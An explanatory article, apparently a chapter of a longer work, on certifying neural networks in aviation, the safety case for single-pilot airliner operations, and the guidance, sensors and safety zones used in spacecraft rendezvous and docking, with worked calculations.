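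Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give critics of the current methods a useful example. They built a network that identifies which light is plugged into an aircraft's computer by measuring its current and voltage, a far simpler task than finding a runway. They followed EASA's development process and met its key objectives. They then examined the same network using the Overarching Properties, a method that NASA and the FAA helped to develop for assessing whether the specified behaviour is what people want, whether the system behaves that way, and whether anything else in it could do harm. This exposed several weaknesses in the argument that the network was safe. The last of the three questions is particularly hard to answer for a neural network, because nobody can identify which parts of it are unnecessary for the specified behaviour.

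The builders' case is convincing for advice that a pilot can check. Bad advice about cruising altitude wastes some fuel. If a traffic detector misses a glider, pilots are no worse off than without the detector, as long as they have kept looking out of the window. As the detector gets better, though, pilots will come to rely on it and look out less. For a landing in fog, where nobody can check the network's output in time, the critics are right that no accepted method yet shows a network to be safe enough. The regulators' limit at software level C reflects the same judgement.

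Updating a network after approval is also difficult. Daedalean planned to collect more data and periodically load better versions into aircraft, and Durand wants a way to do this without repeating the whole approval. But retraining can change every weight, so a new version may fail on a runway that the old one handled well. Developers can quickly rerun the old tests. If they keep adjusting the network until it passes on the same pictures, however, the score gradually stops showing how it will perform on new ones, so they need fresh test data for each version.

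## Deciding how many pilots an airliner needs

An airliner still needs someone aboard who can fly it, because regulators do not yet trust learned systems with its most critical functions and conventional autopilots disconnect after some faults. The need for two people in the cockpit throughout a twelve-hour flight is less obvious. Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, asked EASA to review whether one would sometimes be enough, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*.

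| Arrangement | Who is aboard | What stands in for the missing pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots throughout | Two in the cockpit, plus one or two more on very long flights so that they can take turns to sleep | Nobody is missing |
| One at the controls in cruise | Two, one of whom sleeps while the other flies | Automation, until the sleeper wakes |
| One pilot for the whole flight | One | Automation and staff on the ground |
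| No pilot | Nobody | Automation, perhaps with a remote supervisor |

Most of the argument is about letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots could then fly some routes that now need three or four. Flying with a single pilot supported from the ground would depend on a data link that can fail. Developers have tried flying with no pilot on board only in small aircraft, mostly carrying cargo.

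Pilots already spend short periods in sole charge of the aircraft. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. The manufacturers' plan would leave one pilot alone for two hours or more while the other slept outside the cockpit.

### The 1 per cent rule

A second pilot checks the first one's decisions, shares the work when something breaks, helps a tired colleague stay alert and takes over from a sick one. "Flight Crew Incapacitation", a chapter in the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* (2012) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, explains how aviation doctors have quantified the last of these benefits.

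The doctors began with a target of one fatal accident from any cause in 10 million flight hours. They allowed human failure to cause a tenth of those accidents, and illness to cause a tenth of the human failures. The target for illness was therefore one fatal accident in a billion hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a pilot with a 1 per cent chance of incapacitation in a year has a chance of about one in a million in any given hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of the flight is critical, which on a one-hour flight means roughly the first and last three minutes. If a pilot collapses in those minutes, the other fails to save the aircraft one time in 100. At any other time, the other pilot always copes. The result is

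*1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 10 × 1 in 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour*

Countries that follow the rule let a pilot fly in a two-pilot crew if the yearly risk is no more than 1 per cent. Canada accepts 2 per cent, and the FAA does not use the rule.

The figure of one in 100 comes from simulator tests that a British airline's medical director reported in 1984. In about 800 of them, one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a critical moment, with nothing else wrong. One case in 400 ended in a simulated crash. The doctors raised the rate to one in 100 because pilots in a simulator expect trouble.

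The rule cannot apply to passenger flights with only one pilot. If that pilot collapses in cruise, it is as deadly as a collapse just after take-off unless a machine detects it, selects an airport and lands the aircraft. To keep fatal accidents within one in a billion flight hours, the machine must succeed about 999 times in 1,000.

Proving such a success rate from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3,000 real incapacitations handled without a failure. A thousand airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year with one pilot, would have about four incapacitations a year, so the proof would take 750 years. Emergency autoland, the closest system in service, has made one landing outside tests, with two conscious pilots aboard.

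The required success rate may be higher still. In *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) rechecked the rule's assumptions for the FAA's medical office. They estimated that the average flight lasts two hours and that only 3 per cent of that time is critical. If these figures are right, two pilots do better than the rule's original assumptions imply, so a machine would also have to do better to match them.

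| Assumptions | Share of incapacitations that end in a fatal crash with two pilots | Success rate a machine would need to match this |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the flight critical, second pilot fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 3% critical, fails 1 time in 100 | About 1 in 3,300 | 99.97% |
| 3% critical, fails 1 time in 400 | About 1 in 13,000 | 99.99% |

The table's comparison is slightly too strict on the machine. A crew of two has twice as many people who can fall ill, so a machine beside a lone pilot could fail twice as often and still match the crew's overall record.

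The machine's job is also much easier if a second pilot is asleep on board, because it only has to keep the aircraft level and wake the sleeper, not land. Taken literally, the 1 per cent rule gives no reason to keep both pilots in the cockpit during the cruise, because it assumes that the second pilot never fails there. But the doctors had in mind a second pilot who was awake in the next seat. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas count the assumption that the second pilot never fails among the weakest in the rule.

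### What the medical records show

The rule's estimate of how often pilots fall ill looks cautious. Evans and Radcliffe counted 40 incapacitations, on and off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in 2004, a rate of 0.25 per cent and a quarter of the limit (*The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, 2012). DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher found one medical event for about every 1.7 million flight hours at American airlines between 1993 and 1998 (*In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, 2004).

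Milder illness is far more common. More than 3,000 airline pilots answered anonymous surveys in 1968 and 1988, and about 30 per cent said they had been incapacitated in flight at least once. Three-quarters of the cases involved the stomach or bowels. A pilot who spends twenty minutes in the toilet hardly disturbs a two-pilot flight, and the event may never be officially recorded, but on a single-pilot flight nobody would be at the controls. The system replacing the second pilot would therefore have to take over much more often than the rate of serious illness suggests.

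The records give little evidence of how reliably a second pilot saves the aircraft. DeJohn and colleagues found medical events on 47 flights, seven of which were seriously affected. Two ended in accidents, neither of them fatal. With no fatal accidents in 47 cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one case in 16 is fatal. Forty-seven cases are far too few to test a rate of one in 1,000.

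The calculation also leaves out deliberate acts. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and flew the Airbus A320 into a mountainside, killing all 150 people aboard. Planned periods of flying alone would regularly give pilots the same opportunity.

### EASA's study of one pilot in cruise

EASA commissioned a three-year study of these plans, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) focuses on the plan to let one pilot sleep in cruise. The researchers listed the situations a crew may face, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and worked out what would change in each if only one pilot were awake. They used medical literature, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, the rest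 period lasted up to two and a half hours, including time for the pilot to wake up and be briefed.

One experiment in an A320 simulator examined tiredness. The pilots flying alone were bored rather than overworked, and 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

A sleeping pilot is also slow to help. People wake up groggy, a state called sleep inertia, and earlier research suggests it can impair their thinking for up to 35 minutes. By comparison, the emergency on Air France 447 lasted less than four and a half minutes.

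In the experiments, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for a fixed time. Most pilots found this rule hard to obey, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch an emergency. Crews also said it was difficult to start working as a team again.

Encouragingly, crews in the simulator handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes, so the test did not show how one pilot would cope while the other was still in bed.

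The second experiment, in an A350 simulator, tested failures and a medical emergency in the cabin. A complicated system failure gave some lone pilots a very high workload, while others managed comfortably. Machines can help a good deal by showing the next step of a procedure and sending the effects of the failure straight to the tablet that calculates landing performance, so the pilot does not have to type them in. But the participants considered a working autopilot essential, and a fault like the one on flight 447 would leave one person to both fly by hand and find the cause.

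The second pilot's cross-checking was harder to replace, and the researchers found no equipment or procedure that could do so in general. A pilot dealing with the sick passenger made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A computer could compare the altitude a pilot has selected with the one a controller sent by data link, but it would have more trouble judging whether a diversion made sense for a patient whose condition was changing.

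Human pilots sometimes miss each other's mistakes, as the crew of Asiana 214 did. A machine that replaces one of them therefore has to catch mistakes only as often as a human pilot would. It is hard to say what success rate would be enough, because accident records do not show how often pilots catch each other's mistakes.

### Noticing that the pilot is ill

In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of a minute and a half to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. The European researchers found no instrument that could detect as wide a range of problems as another pilot can. A camera can measure how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but sunglasses or poor light may stop it from working. Sensors on the head or chest would measure more, but pilots would probably refuse to wear them.

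The aircraft could prompt the pilot to press a button every few minutes, as some trains do. This would detect an unconscious pilot, but perhaps not a confused one. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would discover a collapse seven and a half minutes late on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A seven-minute delay in detecting that a pilot is incapacitated may be harmless if the autopilot is holding a safe course. It matters much more if another fault occurs in the meantime, or if the pilot is still awake and entering wrong commands. EASA's researchers wanted detection to be as good as a fellow pilot's in every case, which is a reasonable standard for confused pilots but a strict one for unconscious pilots in quiet cruise.

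If an airliner loses cabin pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. An automatic descent would help, but it takes minutes.

Another problem with the plan is that the pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in and cannot go to the toilet. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, which is less than the longest planned solo period.

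### What EASA concluded and did next

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. This does not show that the arrangement is dangerous. The researchers warned that one of the experiments had few participants. Manufacturers had also not given them details of the planned systems for monitoring pilots or supporting briefings, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. But the manufacturers are asking for the rules to change, so it is up to them to supply the evidence.

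The conclusion applies to today's cockpits. EASA now wants to develop and evaluate better equipment on flights that still have two pilots, and it will consider smaller crews only if the equipment proves effective there. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants first, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. EASA had signalled the change in its January 2025 safety plan, five months before the study came out, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

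This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because a second pilot is there to catch the machine's mistakes. Pilots would soon notice if an illness detector raised false alarms, but finding out how many real illnesses it missed would take much longer, because there are so few.

EASA's June 2026 draft guidance on AI does not alter the two-pilot rule.

### One pilot in a jet certified for two

In late September 2026, the FAA tightened its rules on flying business jets alone. Since 1984, it had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended those exemptions. Other Citations, including some closely related models, are approved for a single pilot.

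The first reason was poor compliance. The exemptions belonged to training companies, which checked pilots and then had no further contact with them. Some examiners had falsified records, and 13 of the 14 holders in one category lost their exemptions or could not extend them because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the FAA's questions.

The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents. Citations certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice as many accidents, for the number of aircraft, as Citations approved for one pilot and flown that way. The comparison has several weaknesses:

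- It counts aircraft and not flight hours. If the first group flew twice as much, the rate per hour would be the same. If those older jets flew less, the difference would be even greater than it looks.
- The FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard. It calls them conservative.
- The aircraft differ in age and design, and the FAA's own findings suggest that some of the pilots had been badly trained.

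More importantly for airliners, the comparison is between two groups of lone pilots, so it does not measure how much safety a second pilot adds. But it is consistent with EASA's view that the cockpit has to suit the size of the crew.

The notice cites two crashes, both still under investigation. One near San Diego in May 2025 killed six people aboard and injured eight on the ground. The other, in December, killed all seven people on a Citation II at Statesville, North Carolina. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that the Statesville pilot's son, who was also aboard, held a private licence but was not qualified to act as second pilot.

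Business aviation groups asked for a 90-day delay and complained that the FAA had not released the accident data, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. That complaint is fair because nobody outside the FAA can check a doubled accident rate without the data. In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford said he was open to a new path to single-pilot flying based on extra training and approved changes to the aircraft, AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports. He insisted on "at least an equivalent level of safety", the same test that the airliner plan failed in Europe.

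### Tired pilots

A survey of 7,200 European airline pilots in August and September 2026 suggests that many already struggle to stay awake. AVweb (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent had experienced at least one microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting seconds, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Of those surveyed, 24.2 per cent said that when they are too tired or unfit to fly, they do not report it and fly anyway. Only 11.9 per cent trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

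The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, published the survey, and the safety consultancy Baines Simmons wrote the report. Tired pilots may have been more willing to answer, and the questions covered the busiest weeks of the year, so the true share could be well below three-quarters, though still worrying.

Suppose each pilot is asleep for one minute in every 1,000 on duty. If they fell asleep independently, both would be asleep at the same time for one minute in a million. With only one pilot, there would be nobody awake at the controls for a thousand times as long. In practice, two pilots on the same night flight get tired together, so the second one helps less than this calculation suggests.

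Supporters of smaller crews can reply that planned sleep in a proper bed is better than nodding off in the seat. EASA's researchers agreed that pilots would have more chances to rest, but could not tell whether the pilots would end up less tired. Airlines could also offer more rest today without leaving a pilot alone at the controls.

### Who wants smaller crews

Airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights, which would save money and ease pilot shortages. If a third pilot costs $300 an hour in pay, training and hotels, flying without one would save $12 a passenger on a twelve-hour flight with 300 passengers. But Rutten and colleagues expected no such benefit under current limits on working hours, so the saving depends on regulators also letting two pilots work longer flights.

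Supporters of smaller crews also point out that in the 1950s an airliner might carry a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and that machines gradually took over the first three jobs. This is a fair argument about workload, but removing a pilot is different because each earlier cut left two people who could fly.

Airbus and Cathay Pacific had hoped to introduce by 2025 long flights with one pilot in the cockpit most of the time, according to Forbes BiH. Manufacturers have since become more cautious, and Mediafax reports that they expect people to remain central to flying for the foreseeable future.

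Pilots' unions almost everywhere oppose the idea. IFALPA, their international federation, argues that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for the absence of one. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the American union ALPA, makes a medical case that relies on the thousandfold reduction in risk from the 1 per cent rule. That figure fits a flight with only one pilot aboard better than one where a second pilot is asleep nearby. ALPA's stronger argument is that European rules allow some pilots with medical conditions to fly only with a qualified copilot.

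Unions also have jobs to protect, since smaller crews would need fewer pilots. Manufacturers want to sell aircraft that are cheaper to run, so both sides have a stake in the outcome. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes how cabin crew, engineers and controllers have joined the unions' campaign through their own federation. But the unions' main objections match those of EASA's researchers.

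### What Congress and passengers want

FAA regulations require airlines in the United States to fly with at least two pilots. In 2018, a House bill proposed research into cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with remote help, which angered unions, as SMART Union reported at the time. Congress has since told the FAA, in a statement accompanying the funding law for the 2026 fiscal year, not to spend that money on reducing airline crews.

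ALPA (2026) described this instruction as directing the FAA to ensure two "fully rested" pilots at all times. View from the Wing, an airline blog, objects that the instruction does not mention rest and is not part of the law's text. The blog's reading is closer to the wording. Aviation A2Z's *Two Pilots Forever* (2026) adds that the package mainly funded agencies until 30 September 2026, so the instruction was not the permanent guarantee that the article's title suggests.

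Airlines would have to persuade passengers as well. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54 per cent said they were unlikely to take a flight with no pilot, and 17 per cent said they were likely to. People do not always act on such answers when they see the fare. They may also feel differently about a flight with two pilots aboard, even if one is asleep.

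## Bringing two spacecraft together, step by step

Airliners still carry two pilots, but spacecraft have docked with nobody aboard since 1967. Their computers run the same loop of navigation, guidance and control as an aircraft's autopilot. The guidance is less intuitive, because a spacecraft in orbit cannot reach another one just by steering toward it.

### Why speeding up leaves a spacecraft behind

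Suppose a space station circles the Earth every 5,560 seconds, which puts it about 405 kilometres up. A second spacecraft, the chaser, is in the same orbit 100 metres behind. If it fires its engine to go 0.1 metres per second faster, it moves towards the station for about eleven minutes. But the extra speed also carries it into a slightly higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. One revolution later, the chaser is about 1.7 kilometres further back than when it started. To catch up, it has to slow down, which drops it into a lower, quicker orbit.

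Engineers calculate this motion with equations that W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published in 1960. Petersen, Caverly and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Constrained Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking*, put the target at the centre of a set of axes that travel round the Earth with it. Slightly rearranged, their equations are:

*ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + X*

*ÿ = −2nẋ + Y*

*z̈ = −n²z + Z*

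- *x* is the chaser's height above the target, measured straight out from the Earth.
- *y* is its distance ahead of the target, in the direction of flight.
- *z* is its distance to the left of the orbit, for someone facing forward with the Earth below.
- *n* is the angle, in radians, that the target travels round the Earth each second. Here it is 2π ÷ 5,560, or 0.00113.
- *X*, *Y* and *Z* are the accelerations that the chaser's engines produce in those three directions.
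- One dot over a letter means its rate of change, which is a speed. Two dots mean an acceleration.

Take a chaser in a circular orbit 1 kilometre lower, with its engines off. Its height stays at −1,000 metres, so *ẋ* and *ẍ* are both zero, and the first equation gives

*ẏ = −1.5 × n × x = 1.5 × 0.00113 × 1,000 = 1.70 metres per second*

In 5,560 seconds the chaser gains about 9.4 kilometres on the station. The gain per revolution is always 3π times the difference in height.

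For a forward burn of speed *v* at the station's own height, the solution is

*x = (2v ÷ n) × (1 − cos nt)*

*y = (v ÷ n) × (4 sin nt − 3nt)*

where *t* is the time since the burn. With a burn of 0.1 metres per second, the chaser moves like this relative to its starting point:

| Time after the burn | Height | Position along the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 44 metres up | 42 metres ahead |
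| 19 minutes | 125 metres up | Level with the start |
| 46 minutes (half a revolution) | 354 metres up | 834 metres behind |
| 93 minutes (one revolution) | Back at the original height | 1,668 metres behind |

The equations assume that the target's orbit is circular and that the two craft are close together compared with the size of the orbit. They also leave out air drag and the Earth's bulge. They work well over a few orbits at short range, but the software has to keep correcting the chaser's path with new measurements.

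### Launching into the right plane and catching up

A launch has to put the chaser into the same orbital plane as the target, because changing planes in orbit takes a great deal of propellant. The Earth's rotation carries a launch site through the target's plane twice a day, though rules against flying rockets over populated areas may exclude one of those times. *Orbital Rendezvous*, a textbook chapter, gives the Space Shuttle's launch window for the International Space Station as ten minutes. If a rocket left five minutes late and flew its usual course, its orbit would be tilted about one degree from the station's. Correcting that in space would take a velocity change of about 130 metres per second, over a thousand times the burn in the example above.

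The Earth's equatorial bulge also slowly turns the plane of every orbit, and it turns the planes of lower orbits faster. If a chaser is 100 kilometres below the station, its plane drifts about a quarter of a degree a day relative to the station's. *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* explains that planners have to compensate for this drift during launch and phasing.

During phasing, the chaser catches up with the station by flying in a lower orbit, where it gains ground with every revolution. From 100 kilometres below, it gains about 940 kilometres each time. Catching up takes a little over three hours if the station is 2,000 kilometres ahead after launch, and two days if it is 30,000 kilometres ahead. The chaser cannot go much lower to save time, because air drag becomes too strong at an altitude of about 200 kilometres.

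Fast phasing spares a crew two days in a cramped capsule, but it works only when the station is in the right place at launch, and it leaves little time to measure and correct the orbit. Slow phasing allows launches on more days. Planners can adjust the chaser's height to choose when it arrives, for example so that sunlight falls on the docking port. Ground controllers usually plan these burns using data from ground radar, radio tracking through relay satellites, or the chaser's own satellite navigation.

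### The far approach and the sensors

Within a few tens of kilometres, the chaser starts measuring its position relative to the target directly, instead of comparing two separately measured orbits. Suppose it is 10 kilometres below the station and must reach a waiting point 3 kilometres behind it. When the chaser is 26.6 kilometres behind, it fires its thrusters to speed up by 2.8 metres per second. Over the next half-revolution it climbs 10 kilometres and gains 23.6 kilometres on the station. A second, equal burn then keeps it at the station's height.

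Each sensor works best over a limited range of distances. These are typical:

| Distance | Sensors | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 kilometres | Ground radar, satellite navigation | The orbit of each spacecraft |
| 50 kilometres to a few hundred metres | Satellite navigation on both craft, radio ranging, radar, narrow-view camera | Direction and distance to the target |
| The last few hundred metres | Lidar, wide-view cameras | Precise position and, close in, the target's orientation |

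Satellite navigation is much more accurate when both spacecraft have receivers, because many of the errors are the same for both and cancel when one position is subtracted from the other. But the target has to send its measurements to the chaser by radio. Radio ranging measures distance by timing a signal between the two craft, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. If the target has reflectors in known places around its port, a lidar can also measure which way the port is facing.

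A camera is light and needs no help from the target, but a distant target appears only as a dot, which shows its direction but not its distance. Doubling every distance and speed in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations gives another possible path along which the camera would record exactly the same directions. Petersen and colleagues describe firing the engine to resolve this ambiguity. A burn of known size changes the view more if the target is near than if it is far away, so the chaser can use extra propellant to work out its distance from the target.

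*Adaptive End-to-End Architecture for Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation and Control*, by Kruger, Guffanti and colleagues, describes a software package that combines satellite navigation, a radio link and two cameras. The software has to switch sensors smoothly as the two spacecraft get closer. Each switch is risky because the new sensor may give a different reading from the old one.

### Waiting points and what happens if the engines stop

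Planners like to put waiting points directly ahead of the target or behind it. At the same height and speed as the target, the chaser would ideally stay there without using its engines. If it is 10 metres too low, it will drift forward 94 metres per revolution, so it still needs small corrections. Waiting directly below the target takes more propellant. At 100 metres below, the engines would have to push upwards all the time, using about 1.4 metres per second of speed change every hour.

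A waiting point gives controllers or software time to check the sensors before the next move. The move itself should be passively safe, meaning that the chaser will miss the target if its engines stop working. *Orbital Rendezvous* compares two ways of hopping forward along the orbit. For a hop of 1 kilometre towards our station, from 3 kilometres behind to 2, they look like this:

| | Push towards the Earth | Slow down |
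|---|---|---|
| First burn | 0.28 metres per second | 0.06 metres per second |
| Time for the hop | Half a revolution | One revolution |
| If the engines fail before the stopping burn | The chaser loops back to its starting point | The chaser goes on gaining 1 kilometre per revolution |

Slowing down takes about a fifth of the propellant. But if the engines then fail, the chaser reaches the station's exact position two revolutions later. A hop of a different length would make it pass underneath instead, as long as the burn was accurate.

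*Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) uses a spiral path for the ClearSpace-1 debris-removal mission. The third Clohessy-Wiltshire equation describes how a chaser swings from side to side once per revolution. If planners time this swing so that the chaser is furthest to the side when it is level with the target, and furthest above or below when it has no sideways offset, the chaser circles the target's line of flight without crossing it. Even a large error in the distance still to go does not cause a collision on this path.

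### The final corridor

For the last few hundred metres, the chaser flies an almost straight line to the port, inside a cone-shaped corridor that narrows towards it, because hops are too slow and their errors too large. Whether the chaser approaches from ahead, behind or below depends largely on where the port is.

A chaser approaching from behind at 0.1 metres per second would curve upwards, as in the table for the forward burn, so its thrusters have to push it gently towards the Earth the whole way. Over 100 metres, this adds about 0.23 metres per second to the velocity change the thrusters must provide, whatever the closing speed. If the chaser approaches from ahead, they have to push it upwards instead. An approach from below uses more propellant if the chaser has to stop and wait, but the chaser naturally tends to fall away from the station, which helps it brake. Its thrusters then need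 to fire less towards the station, where their exhaust could damage or dirty the surfaces.

If the chaser's engines stop when it is 100 metres away and moving at this speed, it will come no closer to the station's centre than 66 metres on the approach from behind and 87 metres on the approach from below, according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. Neither distance leaves much room beside a station that may be 100 metres across.

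Passive safety no longer works closer to the station. If a chaser lost its engines 10 metres below the port while rising at 0.1 metres per second, it would cover the gap in 102 seconds. Orbital motion would shift it by only 1.2 metres in that time, so it would hit the station.

Very small spacecraft can stay safe for longer. Stesina, Niero and Corpino (2026), in *A Four-Steps Analysis for Safe Trajectories Assessment of RVD Missions*, simulated the last 25 metres of a docking between two satellites of about 20 kilograms each. The chaser approached at 5 centimetres per second, slowed to 2 and made contact at 0.5. They shut down its engines at three points, the last after it had failed to brake about 3 metres out, and it drifted clear each time. By the equations above, a chaser drifting from 3 metres at 2 centimetres per second passes about half a metre from the target's centre. That is enough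 clearance for two objects roughly 20 by 20 by 30 centimetres, but not for anything the size of a crew capsule.

### Keep-out zones, retreats and aborts

When a path is no longer passively safe, the chaser needs a working engine to avoid hitting the target. Planners therefore define zones around the target that the chaser may enter only after passing a set of checks. The European Space Agency (ESA) updated its safety guidelines for such approaches in 2024. Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2023), in *Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations*, describe an outer approach zone that typically extends a few kilometres from the target and an inner keep-out zone of around a hundred metres.

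The size of the keep-out sphere varies with the mission. The International Space Station's has a radius of 200 metres. For ClearSpace-1, Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate the radius by adding together the farthest distance each spacecraft extends from its centre, then increasing the total by half. If the chaser extended 3 metres and the target 1 metre, the radius would be 6 metres.

The ClearSpace-1 chaser must have a reliable estimate of the target's position and have shown that its burns work before it enters the outer zone. Before it enters the inner zone, it must also be able to measure and control its orientation relative to the target. Mission rules specify whether people or software give permission to enter.

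If something goes wrong, the chaser has three main responses:

- **Hold.** It stays at a waiting point, for example while a sensor restarts.
- **Retreat.** It goes back to an earlier waiting point because the approach is unlikely to succeed, although there is no immediate danger. It may try again later.
- **Abort.** It makes an escape burn because a collision is possible. It may not be able to resume the mission afterwards.

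Software can choose between a retreat and an abort by using two corridors, one inside the other. Leaving the inner corridor triggers a retreat, and leaving the outer one triggers an abort. Very close to the target, a retreat may be too gentle, so in the ClearSpace-1 design, leaving the inner corridor there triggers an abort. Comellini and colleagues list other possible triggers, including losing sight of the target for too long, conflicting sensor readings, and thrusters already at full thrust.

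An escape burn away from the station can lead the chaser to pass beneath it. Suppose a chaser 100 metres behind the station backs away at 0.1 metres per second. It has slowed down, so it drops into a lower orbit and overtakes the station, passing about 200 metres underneath after 25 minutes, right at the edge of the 200-metre sphere. If it backed away at 0.3 metres per second, it would pass about 470 metres below and be nearly 5 kilometres ahead after one revolution. Planners calculate suitable burns in advance and check that the chaser will stay clear long enough for people to work out what to do next.

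The abort must still work after any single failure. It must also come before the chaser's usual response to a serious fault, which is to switch off most equipment, turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions, because doing that on a collision course would be disastrous. Just before contact, the chaser passes a point after which an escape burn would be more dangerous than carrying on.

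### How the software estimates and plans

All these rules depend on knowing where the chaser is, and no single measurement is good enough. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the chaser's position and speed from its last estimate, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. ClearSpace-1's close-range filter predicts with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations.

Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 50.0 metres with a typical error of 0.4 metres, and the lidar reads 50.5 metres with a typical error of 0.2. The weight given to the measurement is

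*0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8*

The new estimate is 50.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 50.4 metres. Its typical error is 0.18 metres, smaller than that of either source. If the lidar had read 53 metres, the difference from the prediction would have been nearly seven times its typical size, and the software should reject the reading. But a filter that underestimates the error in its predictions will also reject good readings. Designers therefore program it to keep adding to its error estimate to allow for unknown disturbances.

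Guidance software then has to find a path. It typically looks for the series of burns with the smallest total change of speed that gets the chaser to the next waiting point on time, subject to limits such as these:

- The path must obey the equations of motion, and no burn may exceed what the thrusters can deliver.
- The chaser must stay out of the keep-out zone or, once inside, within its corridor.
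- The target must stay in the camera's view, without the Sun behind it.
- The closing speed must fall as the distance shrinks.
- If the engines stop after any burn, the chaser must drift clear of the target for a set time.

A common speed rule limits the closing speed to a fixed fraction of the distance. If the limit is 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance, the chaser can close at up to 0.4 metres per second at 200 metres and 0.05 metres per second at 25 metres. A chaser that followed this rule exactly would never arrive, because it would keep slowing down as it got closer. If it held 0.05 metres per second from 25 metres onwards, the approach from 200 metres would take about 26 minutes.

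Computers can solve many of these problems quickly, with a guarantee of finding the best solution, if the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A corridor is convex, but the space around a keep-out sphere is not, because a line between points on opposite sides goes through the sphere. To get around this, the software can place an imaginary flat wall between the chaser and the sphere, forbid the chaser to cross it, and move the wall as the chaser travels. This may rule out some better paths, but it makes the calculation manageable.

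The chaser can recalculate its whole path every few seconds, which handles errors well but needs a lot of computing power. Marinò notes in *Time-Optimal Guidance and Control for Spacecraft Interception in LEO* that this can be too much for a small spacecraft's processor. Alternatively, the chaser can calculate a path less often and use a simpler controller to follow it. Kruger and colleagues also use a separate safety module to predict the closest approach. This is a sensible precaution against planner mistakes, although the module and the planner still rely on the same position estimate.

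### Making contact

If a robotic arm is going to catch the chaser, the chaser only has to hold still within reach. To dock, it has to fly into the port at the right speed and angle. NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD)* (2022) recommends that docking mechanisms cope with these conditions at first touch:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0.05 to 0.10 metres per second |
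| Sideways speed | 0.04 metres per second |
| Sideways offset | 0.10 metres |
| Tilt of the port (pitch and yaw combined) | 4 degrees |
| Roll about the docking axis | 4 degrees |
| Rate of tilt, and rate of roll | 0.20 degrees per second each |

The chaser must close at a minimum speed because it may bounce off before the latches catch if it arrives too gently. At 0.10 metres per second, a 10-tonne chaser carries 50 joules of energy, about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre. A movable ring on one craft absorbs this energy and pulls the two into line. Hooks then clamp them together tightly enough to seal the passage between them.

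These figures are design recommendations, and planners can adjust them for a particular pair of spacecraft. The standard's binding requirements concern the shape of the parts and the forces they must withstand. A mechanism has to cope with nearly all the limits at once, so designers have to consider the errors together. In the standard's example of a 10-tonne vehicle, the port is 3.5 metres from the centre of mass. If the vehicle tilts by 4 degrees about that centre, the port moves sideways by 24 centimetres, more than twice the permitted offset. The software therefore has to control the port's position by adjusting the vehicle's position and orientation together.

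### Why ground control is often too slow

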